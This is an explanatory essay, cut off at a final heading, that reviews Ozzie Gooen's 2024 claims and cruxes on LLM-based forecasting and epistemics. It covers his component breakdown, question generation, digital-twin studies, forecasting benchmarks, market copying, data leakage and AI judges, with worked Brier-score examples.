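# Ozzie Gooen's 2024 Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting and Epistemics

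## What did Gooen propose in 2024?

"My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting & Epistemics" is an essay about using large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to analyse uncertain questions and forecast events. Ozzie Gooen posted it on 26 June 2024 on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. "Epistemics" is that community's word for how people and institutions form their beliefs.

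Gooen started the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit, in 2019. Its main products were Squiggle, a programming language for estimates that include uncertainty, and Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for the same purpose. The EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* entry says QURI had received more than $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund by June 2022. In the June 2026 post *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen wrote that he had mainly been the only staff member for its last year.

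Gooen offered the 2024 essay as rough notes, published early to start a discussion. LLMs then struggled to approach the accuracy of a human crowd, according to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025). The best-known result to the contrary was based on 30 questions.

### The terms

Judgmental forecasting means putting probabilities on events that structured data and a statistical model cannot predict alone, such as whether two governments will sign a treaty. Superforecasters are people with a record of doing this unusually well. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

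Brier score = (forecast − outcome)², averaged over all questions.

Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) class the Brier score among the scoring rules that discourage unjustified confidence.

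Gooen's terms cover more than forecasting. An *epistemic process* is any set of procedures for analysing an uncertain question, whether carried out by one journalist or by a large system of people and software. An *LLM-based epistemic process*, or LEP, relies on language models for most or all of that work, though he expects models to do perhaps a tenth of it at first. *Scaffolding* is the software around a model that fits it to a task, including search tools, databases, prompts and repeated calls to the model.

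### Eighteen claims

The essay's core is a set of numbered claims in four groups, with the numbering starting afresh in each.

| Group | Claims |
|---|---|
| Benefits | 1. People who could forecast much better would make few foreseeable mistakes. 2. More capable organisations would coordinate better. 3. Developers can cap the harm by using their own tools to decide whether to continue. 4. Better forecasting would bring more experiment and innovation. 5. AI forecasting will reach much deeper into ordinary life and software than prediction markets have. 6. Even simple AI forecasting systems should look very different from human ones. |
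| Viability | 1. LLMs can automate all or almost all of a conventional epistemic process. 2. Much communication is predictable, especially with knowledge of the author. 3. LLM epistemics should be easier to study and improve than human epistemics. 4. LLMs will enter epistemic work gradually. |
| Scaffolding | 1. Ambitious LEPs will need a lot of it. 2. Heavy scaffolding has significant downsides. 3. It favours centralised systems. 4. It costs a lot, so few people have reason to build it. 5. New technologies or startups could change it greatly. |
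| Benchmarks | 1. Measuring human forecasting is very hard, and people often do it badly. 2. Portable LEPs could serve as baselines. 3. Standardised LEPs could be good judges of subjective questions. |

Gooen also describes four ways the work could fail. Nonprofit projects might make no difference, which he thinks is the most likely failure. Governments, companies or AI developers might misuse better forecasting. Smarter systems might make the world more complex and therefore less stable. Finally, muddled terminology might hold back the research.

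A *crux* is an open question whose answer would change a conclusion or a plan. Gooen labels two questions as cruxes. The first is whether AI developers will use these tools in their own work without becoming more willing or better able to make AI safe. The second is whether progress will come from scaffolding or from the models themselves.

### One question, thirteen components

Gooen divides an LEP into thirteen components, and calls this only one attempt at a breakdown. What each component would do can be illustrated with an invented case in which a city is planning a bus line and councillors wonder whether anyone will use it.

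*Question generation* turns the worry into a checkable question, such as whether the line will carry at least 9,000 passengers on an average weekday in December 2028. *Data collection* fetches census counts, the draft timetable and ridership on existing lines. *Data prioritisation* picks what to fetch next for a given budget. Gooen thinks reinforcement learning (training by reward) could teach this, because a fast automatic forecaster makes it possible to measure how much each new dataset improves accuracy. *Human elicitation* gathers information that no database holds. For example, the system might survey residents or email a retired route planner and offer a fee. The system saves anything it learns that will be useful again, such as "new lines here take eighteen months to fill up", in a *world model*, a store of assumptions, program code and text that other LEPs could share.

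*Numeric modelling* means calculating the estimate. Suppose 50,000 people live within a short walk, 12% of them ride a bus on a weekday, 60% of those riders would switch, and each makes two trips. That gives 7,200 passengers. A second method, multiplying 180 hours of daily bus service by 45 boardings an hour, gives 8,100. Gooen suggests trying very different approaches and combining the answers, and averaging these two gives 7,650. If the error in that estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2,000, the chance of reaching 9,000 is about 25%.

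That figure assumes the line opens on time. *Decomposition* breaks the problem into parts that LLMs work on separately, and one part is the opening date. If the line has an 80% chance of opening on time, and only a 5% chance of hitting the target if it opens late, the answer becomes 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.21. *Forecasting* produces the final number. Gooen would consider a specialised model for this step, since companies tune their chatbots partly to please users, which somewhat worsens calibration (the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen).

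Before the vote, *presentation* draws a chart that the councillors can read without error, and *distribution* sends it to their inboxes. *Idea generation* suggests alternatives, such as a bus every ten minutes, which the system can also forecast. In January 2029, *resolution* looks up the ridership. If the line fell short, the forecast scores 0.044. *Orchestration* starts each of the other components when it is needed and keeps a record that people can inspect.

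For most components, Gooen writes an "example performance question", a test with fixed inputs and a fixed budget. For numeric modelling, the task is to estimate a variable as accurately as possible using only up to N calls to an LLM. For the world model, it is to contribute whatever makes a given forecasting model most accurate on a given question. For question generation, it is to write the five questions on a topic that will give readers the most useful results, knowing that a separate system will then devote equal resources to each. The first two tests can be scored numerically, but the third depends on what someone considers useful, as does another test, which is to produce the dashboard a particular user would like best.

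Builders have since put several of these jobs into a single agent. The one in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) can search a news archive, read articles and run its own code for base rates and simulations. It can also keep a "belief notebook", a small world model in plain text, from one forecasting date to the next. But merging the jobs makes errors harder to trace. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports that such agents often gather plenty of evidence and then reduce it to a story, with no explicit intermediate steps to check once the answer is known. If the bus forecast turns out wrong, nobody can tell whether the error was in the arithmetic or the opening date. Gooen's insistence on a trail that people can debug therefore looks well judged.

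### Can models do almost every step?

In viability claim 1, Gooen says seven jobs "can be automated": writing forecasting questions, resolving them, gathering data from computers, asking experts questions, forecasting, drawing charts and tailoring information to a reader. Gooen adds that this does not mean they can be automated cheaply or well.

The fullest test of the first two jobs is *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), from the company FutureSearch. It started with 2,500 texts, mostly news stories. Agents with web search drafted 14,073 questions from them, and other agents added exact criteria. Three more agents graded each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could later find the answer. Only questions with top marks on all three were kept, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed.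 Months later, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as tiebreaker.

An expert then checked 100 of the answers by hand. Three questions had no valid answer, and the system got four resolutions wrong. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that about 96% of the questions were sound and about 95% of the resolutions were correct. They compare the 4% of bad questions with roughly 8% on Metaculus, a leading forecasting site where people write the questions. The sample is too small to show that the system does better, since its rate of bad questions could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%. Soundness is also a modest standard, as outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions rejected about a quarter, most of them as trivial or uninteresting.

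The agents had trouble with web forms, pages that load only after a click, and figures buried in long PDFs. For example, they could fail to find a transit agency's ridership if the agency published it only through an interactive dashboard. They also had trouble establishing that something obscure had *not* happened.

Breaking questions into subquestions helped a little. For 500 questions, the researchers had an agent write three to five subquestions, forecast those first, and pass the results to the final forecaster. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of random resamples, which is suggestive. But its extra research took place two days later, so it may have used slightly fresher news.

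The evidence for numerical work is weaker. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. That counts against having an LLM extrapolate a data series itself, but less against Gooen's design, in which the LLM writes a calculation for ordinary software to run. Eliciting information from people remains the least proven job on the list, because the agents of Bosse and colleagues and of *Forecast-Dojo* work from published material and don't question anyone.

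### How predictable are people?

In viability claim 2, which is bolder, Gooen calls much communication "low-entropy", meaning that a decent AI agent that knows the author's history could predict it. As evidence, he cites email software that suggests the next phrase and his own experience of writing with Claude. He argues that systems could eventually approximate what many people believe on many topics, and would need to ask only for the information they cannot predict.

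In information theory, a word that the reader expects with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, which is 0.014 bits at 99% and 3.3 bits at 10%. A long, courteous email declining an invitation may be almost entirely predictable except for the word that declines. *The Perplexity Paradox* (2026) argues that perplexity, the standard measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, tracks how predictable the language is rather than how much the words matter to the task. Writing tools also create some of this predictability. When three AI systems rewrote personal narratives for *Voice Under Revision* (2026), perplexity fell by 4.5% to 22.6%, so ease of writing with Claude is weak evidence of what the writer would have said unaided.

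Predicting people's beliefs is the harder test. Researchers have tried it with "digital twins", models that answer questions as a particular person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the result most favourable to Gooen. Twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on survey questions, adjusted for how consistently people repeat their own answers, compared with 0.74 for twins built only from demographics.

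Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, show why such scores make twins look better than they are. If the average support for bus lanes is 60 out of 100 and one resident answers 65, a twin that answers 60 for everybody is only 5 points off, even though it uses no information about that resident. On all four public datasets, giving everyone the average human answer beat the LLM, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

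They then looked only at how people differ from the average. In a survey that put the same questions to the same people twice, 61% of that variation was stable, so there was plenty to predict. Most of it was specific to the question. For example, one person may like jazz and dislike cilantro. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Newer models did not close the gap, and fine-tuning (further training) on human answers widened it. Twins did much better on support for policies than on other questions, which is somewhat encouraging for Gooen because policy is closer to what an LEP would ask about.

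Two 2026 studies based their predictions on people's own writing instead of a survey profile. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models predict people's answers to personality questionnaires from their texts. In many set-ups the predicted answers stayed close to the population average, though GPT-4 was a partial exception. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict actual comments, reviews and emails from profiles based on at most 20 earlier pieces. Their best system averaged 13.2 out of 100 when another model judged whether it had captured the key points of the real reply. Yet in a live trial with 111 people, 56% called its reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own. Those models were small and had little of each person's writing, so a larger one with years of someone's email might do much better.

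Current models predict phrasing and average opinion well, but they predict individual positions poorly. An LEP could draft the survey and guess the typical answer, but it would still have to ask the route planner. It should also save the planner's reply, because a stored answer is much more useful than a profile.

### Forecasting without tournaments

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on an outcome, and the price serves as the crowd's probability. In a tournament, they compete for the best score. Benefit claim 6 is that AI forecasting should copy neither, because both exist to motivate people. A trained model doesn't have to be motivated with prizes, so questions don't need to be formally resolved to award them. It can forecast on request instead of keeping a forecast up to date in case someone looks, and there is seldom a reason to have many AIs compete.

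Resolved questions are still needed, however, to show whether a forecaster is any good. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 0.7 can expect a Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 0.6 can expect 0.22. On a single question the better forecaster scores either 0.09 or 0.49, so luck outweighs the expected difference of 0.01 until there are a great many questions. That is why Bosse and colleagues built a system to generate questions in bulk, and why researchers still test models on live market events, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes. That paper also reviews work on pooling forecasts, including a 2024 result in which the median forecast of twelve LLMs was about as accurate as a human crowd. Pooling provides a benefit of the crowd without a contest, and Gooen lists averaging among his methods of decomposition. His claim still holds as a claim about incentives,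 but checking accuracy requires something very like a tournament.

Without human limits, forecasts could also take a richer form. Gooen had described this a month earlier, on 21 May 2024, in a post on scorable functions. A *scorable function* is a small program that a forecaster submits instead of a single number. For example, an event might happen at any time during a year but grow less likely as the months pass without it. A forecaster could lower the probability by hand every week, or submit p(t) = 0.9 − 0.8t once, where t is the fraction of the year gone. The platform then uses the function to calculate the forecast for any date and scores it in the usual way.

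A function can also take conditions as inputs. For the bus line, it might return 0.35 with a bus every ten minutes and 0.08 with one every twenty, which is what councillors choosing a timetable need to know. One reader objected that most forecasters rely on intuition, which a sentence expresses better than code does. Gooen answered that nobody can score a vague sentence, and that an LLM could translate it into code. He later became less enthusiastic about the format, as models became able to produce such calculations on request. Another difficulty, whoever writes the code, is that the city will run only one timetable, so the outcome can test only the function's answer for that timetable.

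## How well do these systems forecast, and how can anyone tell?

Gooen expected language models to take over forecasting gradually. In viability claim 4, he compares this to self-driving, which starts as light assistance and later handles most trips alone, but still occasionally needs a person. He would therefore ask what percentage of the work LLMs do, or how the points on Manifold, a prediction market site, are divided between bots, humans and combinations of the two. He thinks it is unhelpful to ask when LLMs will be better than humans. He expected bots to gradually dominate open platforms such as Manifold and Metaculus. He warned that if the platforms handled this badly, human forecasters might leave and the sites could come to feel deserted.

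The number of bots in forecasting tournaments has grown quickly. Metaculus's tournament for bots had 96 entrants in the second quarter of 2025 and 173 in spring 2026, according to Metaculus, and 274 in summer 2026, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Bots also do well against people in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. In one 2026 Cup, humans took the top two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that the best LLMs couldn't compete with the best people, though he now works with Preseen.

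Human forecasters have stayed so far. The Cup ranked 551 people in summer 2025, 539 that fall and 1,130 in spring 2026. Most of the newcomers were casual, however, as the number who answered more than three-quarters of the questions was 51, then 42, then 54. The share of the work that AI does is harder to measure because, as de Neufville notes, top human forecasters already use AI to find information.

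### Two live comparisons

The most reliable tests use questions whose answers nobody knows yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset" questions (for example, whether an inflation rate will be higher on a given date), which software generates from data series, and the other half are "market" questions from forecasting sites. The human standard is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who forecast only once, on 21 July 2024, as Dominus (2026) explains in *The Copier Line*.

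In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. Extending the trend, they projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

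Parity came about four months earlier than that central estimate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into subquestions, searches for recent material, and combines the forecasts of several models. Its p-value against the superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median, which no AI had done before.

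The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in fall 2026 but had apparently not reported them by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July result on 19 November.

FutureEval, the Metaculus benchmark, has a more recent human baseline. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring 2026 season, in which ten of the site's professional forecasters, or Pros, answered 99 of the bots' questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots based on other questions, then combined the forecasts within each group of ten, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

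The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

Score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability).

If the bots forecast 72%, the Pros forecast 80% and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.72/0.80) = −10.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
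|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6, calculated from p = 0.935 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.25% less.

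Wilson found that the best individual forecasters in summer 2026 were still human. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Individual rankings depend more on luck than the team comparison does. Metaculus reports that in spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

### Were the humans at their best?

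Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, directly challenges the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast* (2026). The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, largely alone and with minimal updating, while AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment considers discussion and updating essential to superforecasting, and cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

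Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes some superforecasters who also worried that, with several AI systems tested every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human mark by luck.

FutureEval largely avoids both problems. Its Pros are current and can confer, and because Metaculus chooses the bot team on separate questions, luck in the selection gives a bot no advantage in the match. Good Judgment welcomed the fresh human benchmark and pointed out in July that Metaculus had reported the Pros winning every quarterly competition "by a large margin". That argument no longer holds after the spring and summer results, published in September and December. Neither comparison tests people who revise a forecast over several months, which is part of what Good Judgment's clients pay for.

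Good Judgment's objection to the questions is harder to answer. It notes that the institute's sample market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Existing databases cover both subjects well. Good Judgment would rather use questions from people with decisions to make, where data are often sparse. FutureEval's questions are more varied, but its spring questions also included Tesla's quarterly deliveries and the price of gasoline, and all of them resolved within about five months. A company deciding whether to build a factory in an unstable country can't assume that forecasts for its decision would be as accurate.

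### Copying the market

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, AI systems can see the market's probability before they answer a market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Copying the market is a sensible way to score well, but we can learn little from it about the model's own judgment.

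Dominus measured how much seeing the market price improves models' forecasts. ForecastBench runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price, and publishes results on an index where 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. So without the price, the models did little better than answering 50% every time, and their adjustments to the price made it less accurate.

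More elaborate systems mostly fail to improve on the market too. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The due-date price is a demanding standard because it is ten days newer than the price in the prompts. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard also scored no better than copying the older price would have.

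Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to being exceptions. Each beat the due-date price when Dominus tested it alone, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Testing those two alone is reasonable because other people had already singled them out. The superforecasters had seen market prices as well, and one wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right". Copying therefore doesn't explain away Cassi's result, but the result measures a small improvement on a price that a crowd had already worked out, and the bus line would probably have no such price.

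Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions. An AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and according to its written reasoning for one decision, it had relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters stayed at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. That one success is weak evidence, since a 92% forecast has a Brier score only 0.0064 worse than a 100% forecast when the event happens. Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be stronger evidence.

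### Leaks from the future

Backtesting means testing a forecaster on questions whose answers are already known. It gives quick results because nobody has to wait for events, but the answer may be in the model's training data or in an article its search tool finds. Gooen warned about this in 2024 and said that LLMs should rarely "forecast" events from before their release.

A modest leak of answers is enough to make a model falsely appear to match superforecasters. GPT-4.5's true score was 0.101. If a model with the same true score found the answers to a fifth of the questions and got those exactly right, its score would fall to 0.8 × 0.101 = 0.081, which is the superforecasters' score.

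nikos, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2024), in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, called the early claims of superhuman forecasting widespread and misleading, partly for this reason. They worked at FutureSearch, and disclosed that easy superhuman forecasting would make much of their work obsolete. ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid the problem by asking only about events that have not happened.

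Parity here means only that the data do not show a clear difference between the best specialised AI systems and strong human forecasters on questions with checkable answers that resolve soon. The summer interval is consistent with either team being ahead by about six points, nearly a third of the bots' deficit in mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute considers its own results more consistent with parity than with outperformance, which fits the evidence better than Alexander's claim that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. Parity does not extend to conditional questions, on which AI systems have done worse.

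### Experiments on a forecaster

Gooen's viability claim 3 is that LLM forecasting should be easier to study and improve than human forecasting. A researcher can save a version of a model, run it hundreds of times, change one part, and publish its failures without embarrassing anyone. A researcher can also restrict what a model knows for a backtest, which isn't possible with a person. Gooen also sees a safety advantage, because a public market on whether someone will be assassinated could give a trader a reason to kill them, while a private question to a well-controlled AI system gives nobody that incentive.

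Metaculus has since run the kind of experiment he had in mind. In spring 2026 it entered 65 bots of its own, which used the same prompt but different models and, in some cases, different research tools. In eight pairs, the two bots differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the one that reasoned more won every time. If reasoning made no difference, that would happen once in 256 times, though the pairs were not fully independent because they answered the same questions. The same test would be impossible with people, who can't be given identical knowledge and habits so that only their thinking time differs. Eleven other bots used one model with different search set-ups, and Metaculus found no clear winner among them.

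The advantage is smaller for the systems that forecast best. The maker of the winning bot has published a description of it but not its code, so other researchers can't rerun it. Outside developers could also change their bots during the season, so the winner's final score may reflect more than one version.

Gooen also expected a model's forecasts to get worse as its training data aged. With web search, GPT-4 might make a decent estimate in 2024 of US GDP in 2025, but he would expect it to do worse in 2030 on GDP in 2031. He suggested a simple numerical correction might be possible. ForecastBench is more cautious. According to Dominus, it stops using a model to estimate question difficulty more than a year after the model's training cutoff.

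If a model is given current news, its forecasting may decline slowly at first. OpenAI's o3 was the clear winner among the bots Metaculus ran with the same prompt in the second quarter of 2025, and it still came fourth of 65 in spring 2026. Newer models had overtaken it, but it remained close to GPT-5.2.

### Easy and hard questions

Benchmark claim 1 is that people find it very hard to assess human forecasters and often do it badly. One of Gooen's reasons is that the Brier score ignores difficulty. If an event has a true chance of p and the forecast is f, the expected score is:

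p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first part is unavoidable luck and the second is the forecaster's error. Suppose Ana answers only easy questions, where the event is 95% likely, and always says 85%. Her expected score is 0.0475 + 0.01 = 0.0575. Ben answers only hard questions, where the event is 60% likely, and correctly says 60%. His expected score is 0.24, about four times worse than Ana's, even though his forecasts couldn't be better.

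ForecastBench deals with this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty. For market questions, this is the Brier score of the market price. If market prices match the true probabilities, Ana's adjusted score is 0.01 and Ben's is 0, which puts them in the right order. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, rankings based on adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

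But adjusted numbers are easy to misread. The superforecasters' published index for market questions fell by 4.7 points over four months in 2026, although their forecasts from 2024 had not changed. The index fell because the institute's conversion to a 100-point scale uses the average difficulty of all the market questions, and that average had risen.

Gooen also complains that human tournaments draw different people each time and seldom record how much effort they put in. FutureEval at least sets a time limit for each side. The difference in effort can be large, since de Neufville estimates that an LLM can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

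### Baselines and judges

For benchmark claim 2, Gooen proposes a portable LEP, a simple packaged system that anyone could run alongside a new system, on the same questions and at the same time. The new system's result would be its average improvement over this baseline. Suppose the baseline gives the bus line a 30% chance of reaching its target and the new system gives it 21%. If the line misses the target, the baseline scores 0.09 and the new system 0.044, an improvement of 0.046. If the line reaches the target, they score 0.49 and 0.624, so the new system is worse by 0.134. The average over many questions shows whether the new system's added complexity is worthwhile.

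The Metaculus house bots already largely serve as this kind of baseline, because their prompt has stayed nearly the same since 2024. The best of them came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, fourteenth of 134 that fall and eighteenth of 173 in spring 2026. The bots adopt new models as they appear, so their falling rank suggests that other people's scaffolding has improved. A baseline with a fixed model would instead measure the whole field's progress, but it would also become outdated. Gooen had smaller uses in mind as well. Manifold could open a market at the baseline's probability instead of 50%, and software could flag public estimates that differ sharply from it.

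Benchmark claim 3 concerns questions that call for judgment, such as whether people will generally consider a project a failure. Human judges have quirks that forecasters can't predict. Gooen would name the judge in the question, asking whether a particular LEP, averaged over 20 runs, will call the project a failure. Forecasters could then give that LEP invented future news and see whether it calls the project a failure.

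Averaging 20 runs reduces the noise between them but doesn't remove it. If the LEP would return "failure" 65% of the time, there is still about a one-in-eight chance that 20 runs will not produce a majority for failure. More runs would fix that with little extra compute, but they wouldn't fix a consistent bias in the model or in the wording of its prompt. Being able to run the judge in advance would also help anyone trying to find wording that sways it.

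Gooen returned to AI resolution in a January 2025 post. In December 2025, on QURI's blog, he proposed "opinion fuzzing", which means asking several models the same question, with varied prompts and simulated perspectives, to see how much the answers differ. He wrote that LLM outputs vary substantially across models, prompts and perspectives. This weakens the case for using one model and one prompt as the judge, since 20 runs could agree closely and still depend on how the prompt happened to be worded. A better judge would be a fixed panel of models and prompts, published in advance. Forecasters could still try it out beforehand, and no single prompt would decide the answer.

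The AI judges that Bosse and colleagues built were right about 95% of the time on factual questions. That is accurate enough for another of Gooen's ideas, using an LEP to check human judges' decisions. An LEP with a 5% error rate would disagree with a perfect judge on about five questions in 100, so a dozen disagreements with a human judge would be a good reason to review that judge's decisions. Questions of opinion have no answer key, so the test would be whether people on both sides of a bet accept the panel's ruling.

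## Would better forecasts improve decisions, and could they do harm?

A forecast does good only if someone acts differently because of it. AI systems now roughly match top human forecasters on short-term questions, and most of Gooen's claims about benefits concern what people would do with that ability.

### What better forecasts could do

Benefit claim 1 is that people who could forecast much better would make few foreseeable mistakes. For example, someone about to start an unhealthy relationship with a chatbot could see a forecast of the harm and decide not to. Voters who trust the forecast could learn that one of two candidates is predictably terrible. Surprises would remain, but people can foresee that general precautions against them are worth taking.

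The claim is close to true by definition, since a good enough forecast would catch any foreseeable mistake. A forecast's usefulness depends on whether it covers the options, arrives in time and is believable. Gooen also notes a harmful use. If a forecast could show which reading material would make someone religious or conspiratorial, a religious family could use it to keep its children religious with great certainty.

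Claim 2 is that more capable organisations would coordinate better, with fewer wars and less military spending. Gooen concedes that highly capable players could do badly in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. He expects forecasting to help them avoid such situations. His evidence is the long decline of violence described in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. This is weak support, because the decline has many possible causes besides better prediction.

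Claim 4 is that better forecasting would lead to more experimentation. Suppose radical projects cost $1 million each and have a 5% chance of returning $15 million. Their expected return is $750,000, so they aren't worth funding. If a forecaster can sort them into two equal groups, one with a 9% chance and one with a 1% chance, each project in the first group has an expected return of $1.35 million and is worth funding.

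Whether people would take that bet is less certain. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040, the aim of a new philanthropic project. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. A funder who wants probable successes would turn the project down, while one who multiplies 7% by the value of halving infections might double the grant.

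Claim 5 is that AI forecasting will reach much deeper into ordinary life and software than prediction markets have. Gooen's examples include unusual insurance cases, server maintenance, product sales, project budgets and the choice of LLM for a job. The low cost of AI forecasts supports this claim. One of the forecasts about colds took five minutes and cost $8, compared with weeks and tens of thousands of dollars for a team of superforecasters. Companies also make these decisions repeatedly, so they can check the forecasts against their own results. Claim 5 therefore needs the fewest assumptions of the five.

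### Turning a decision into a question

danspoko, a commenter on Gooen's essay, thought it a big leap from analysis to effective decisions. LLMs might answer ordinary forecasting questions well and still fail at three further jobs: writing conditional questions that capture the options, judging the probabilities, and getting the answers into a live decision. danspoko thought they had better prospects in insurance, where similar cases recur, than in problems that need ethical, political or creative solutions.

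Gooen replied that scorable functions can handle conditional questions, which humans find hard, and that AIs should do at least about as well as people. Developers could train and test them on plentiful data and on artificial situations. He asked for a concrete task at which LLMs would do much worse than people.

danspoko offered a story. For two decades the US government has failed to get a foreign government to sign an agreement, and a forecast gives a 10% chance of success within a year. A new ambassador then meets every member of parliament and promises that the United States will owe them if they support the deal publicly. A year later, the foreign government signs.

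The 10% forecast could still have been right. Suppose there was a 10% chance that someone would try such a plan, a 60% chance of success with it, and a 4.5% chance of success without it. The overall probability is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.045, or about 10%. The ambassador needed to know the 60% figure, but nobody could ask for that forecast before thinking of the plan. As a fair test of the ability to think of plans, danspoko proposed mixing options from LLMs and humans and seeing whose win. Gooen accepted that some human invention would be hard to beat for some time, but thought AI could take over much generic strategic work, such as some hedge fund research.

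The early evidence on judging the probabilities favours danspoko. Alexander, who spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in late 2025 it found AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand the idea of a conditional question. The researchers expected gradual improvement, and in November 2026 they still thought AIs were worse than top superforecasters at these questions. The institute is working on a benchmark that should measure this better.

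### Conditional and causal forecasts

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone making a decision. Suppose the city in the bus example is considering longer buses, and demand is equally likely to be strong or weak. Planners have some sense of which it is, so they buy longer buses 80% of the time when demand is strong and 20% when it is weak. The chance of reaching the passenger target is as follows.

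| | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Longer buses | 40% | 5% |
| Standard buses | 35% | 5% |

If we learn only that the city bought longer buses, demand is probably strong, and the chance of reaching the target is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 33%. With standard buses it is 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 11%. Longer buses appear to triple the chance of success. But buying them doesn't change demand, so a councillor should weight strong and weak demand equally in both cases:

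P(target if the city chooses longer buses) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 22.5%.

The same calculation for standard buses gives 20%. The buses add 2.5 percentage points, and the rest of the gap comes from demand.

The researchers who spoke to Alexander suggested the same approach for AI: forecast the outcome under every combination of background conditions, then change only the decision. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but feasible for software. The method fails if the list of conditions omits an important common cause, or if it holds fixed something the decision would change, such as how crowded the buses are.

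Companies already sell both kinds of forecast. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use the conditional tool for how the world might turn out and a separate "decision" tool for choices they control, such as how much to fund a project. Alexander knew of no studies of how well such causal forecasting works.

### Experiments in a strategy game

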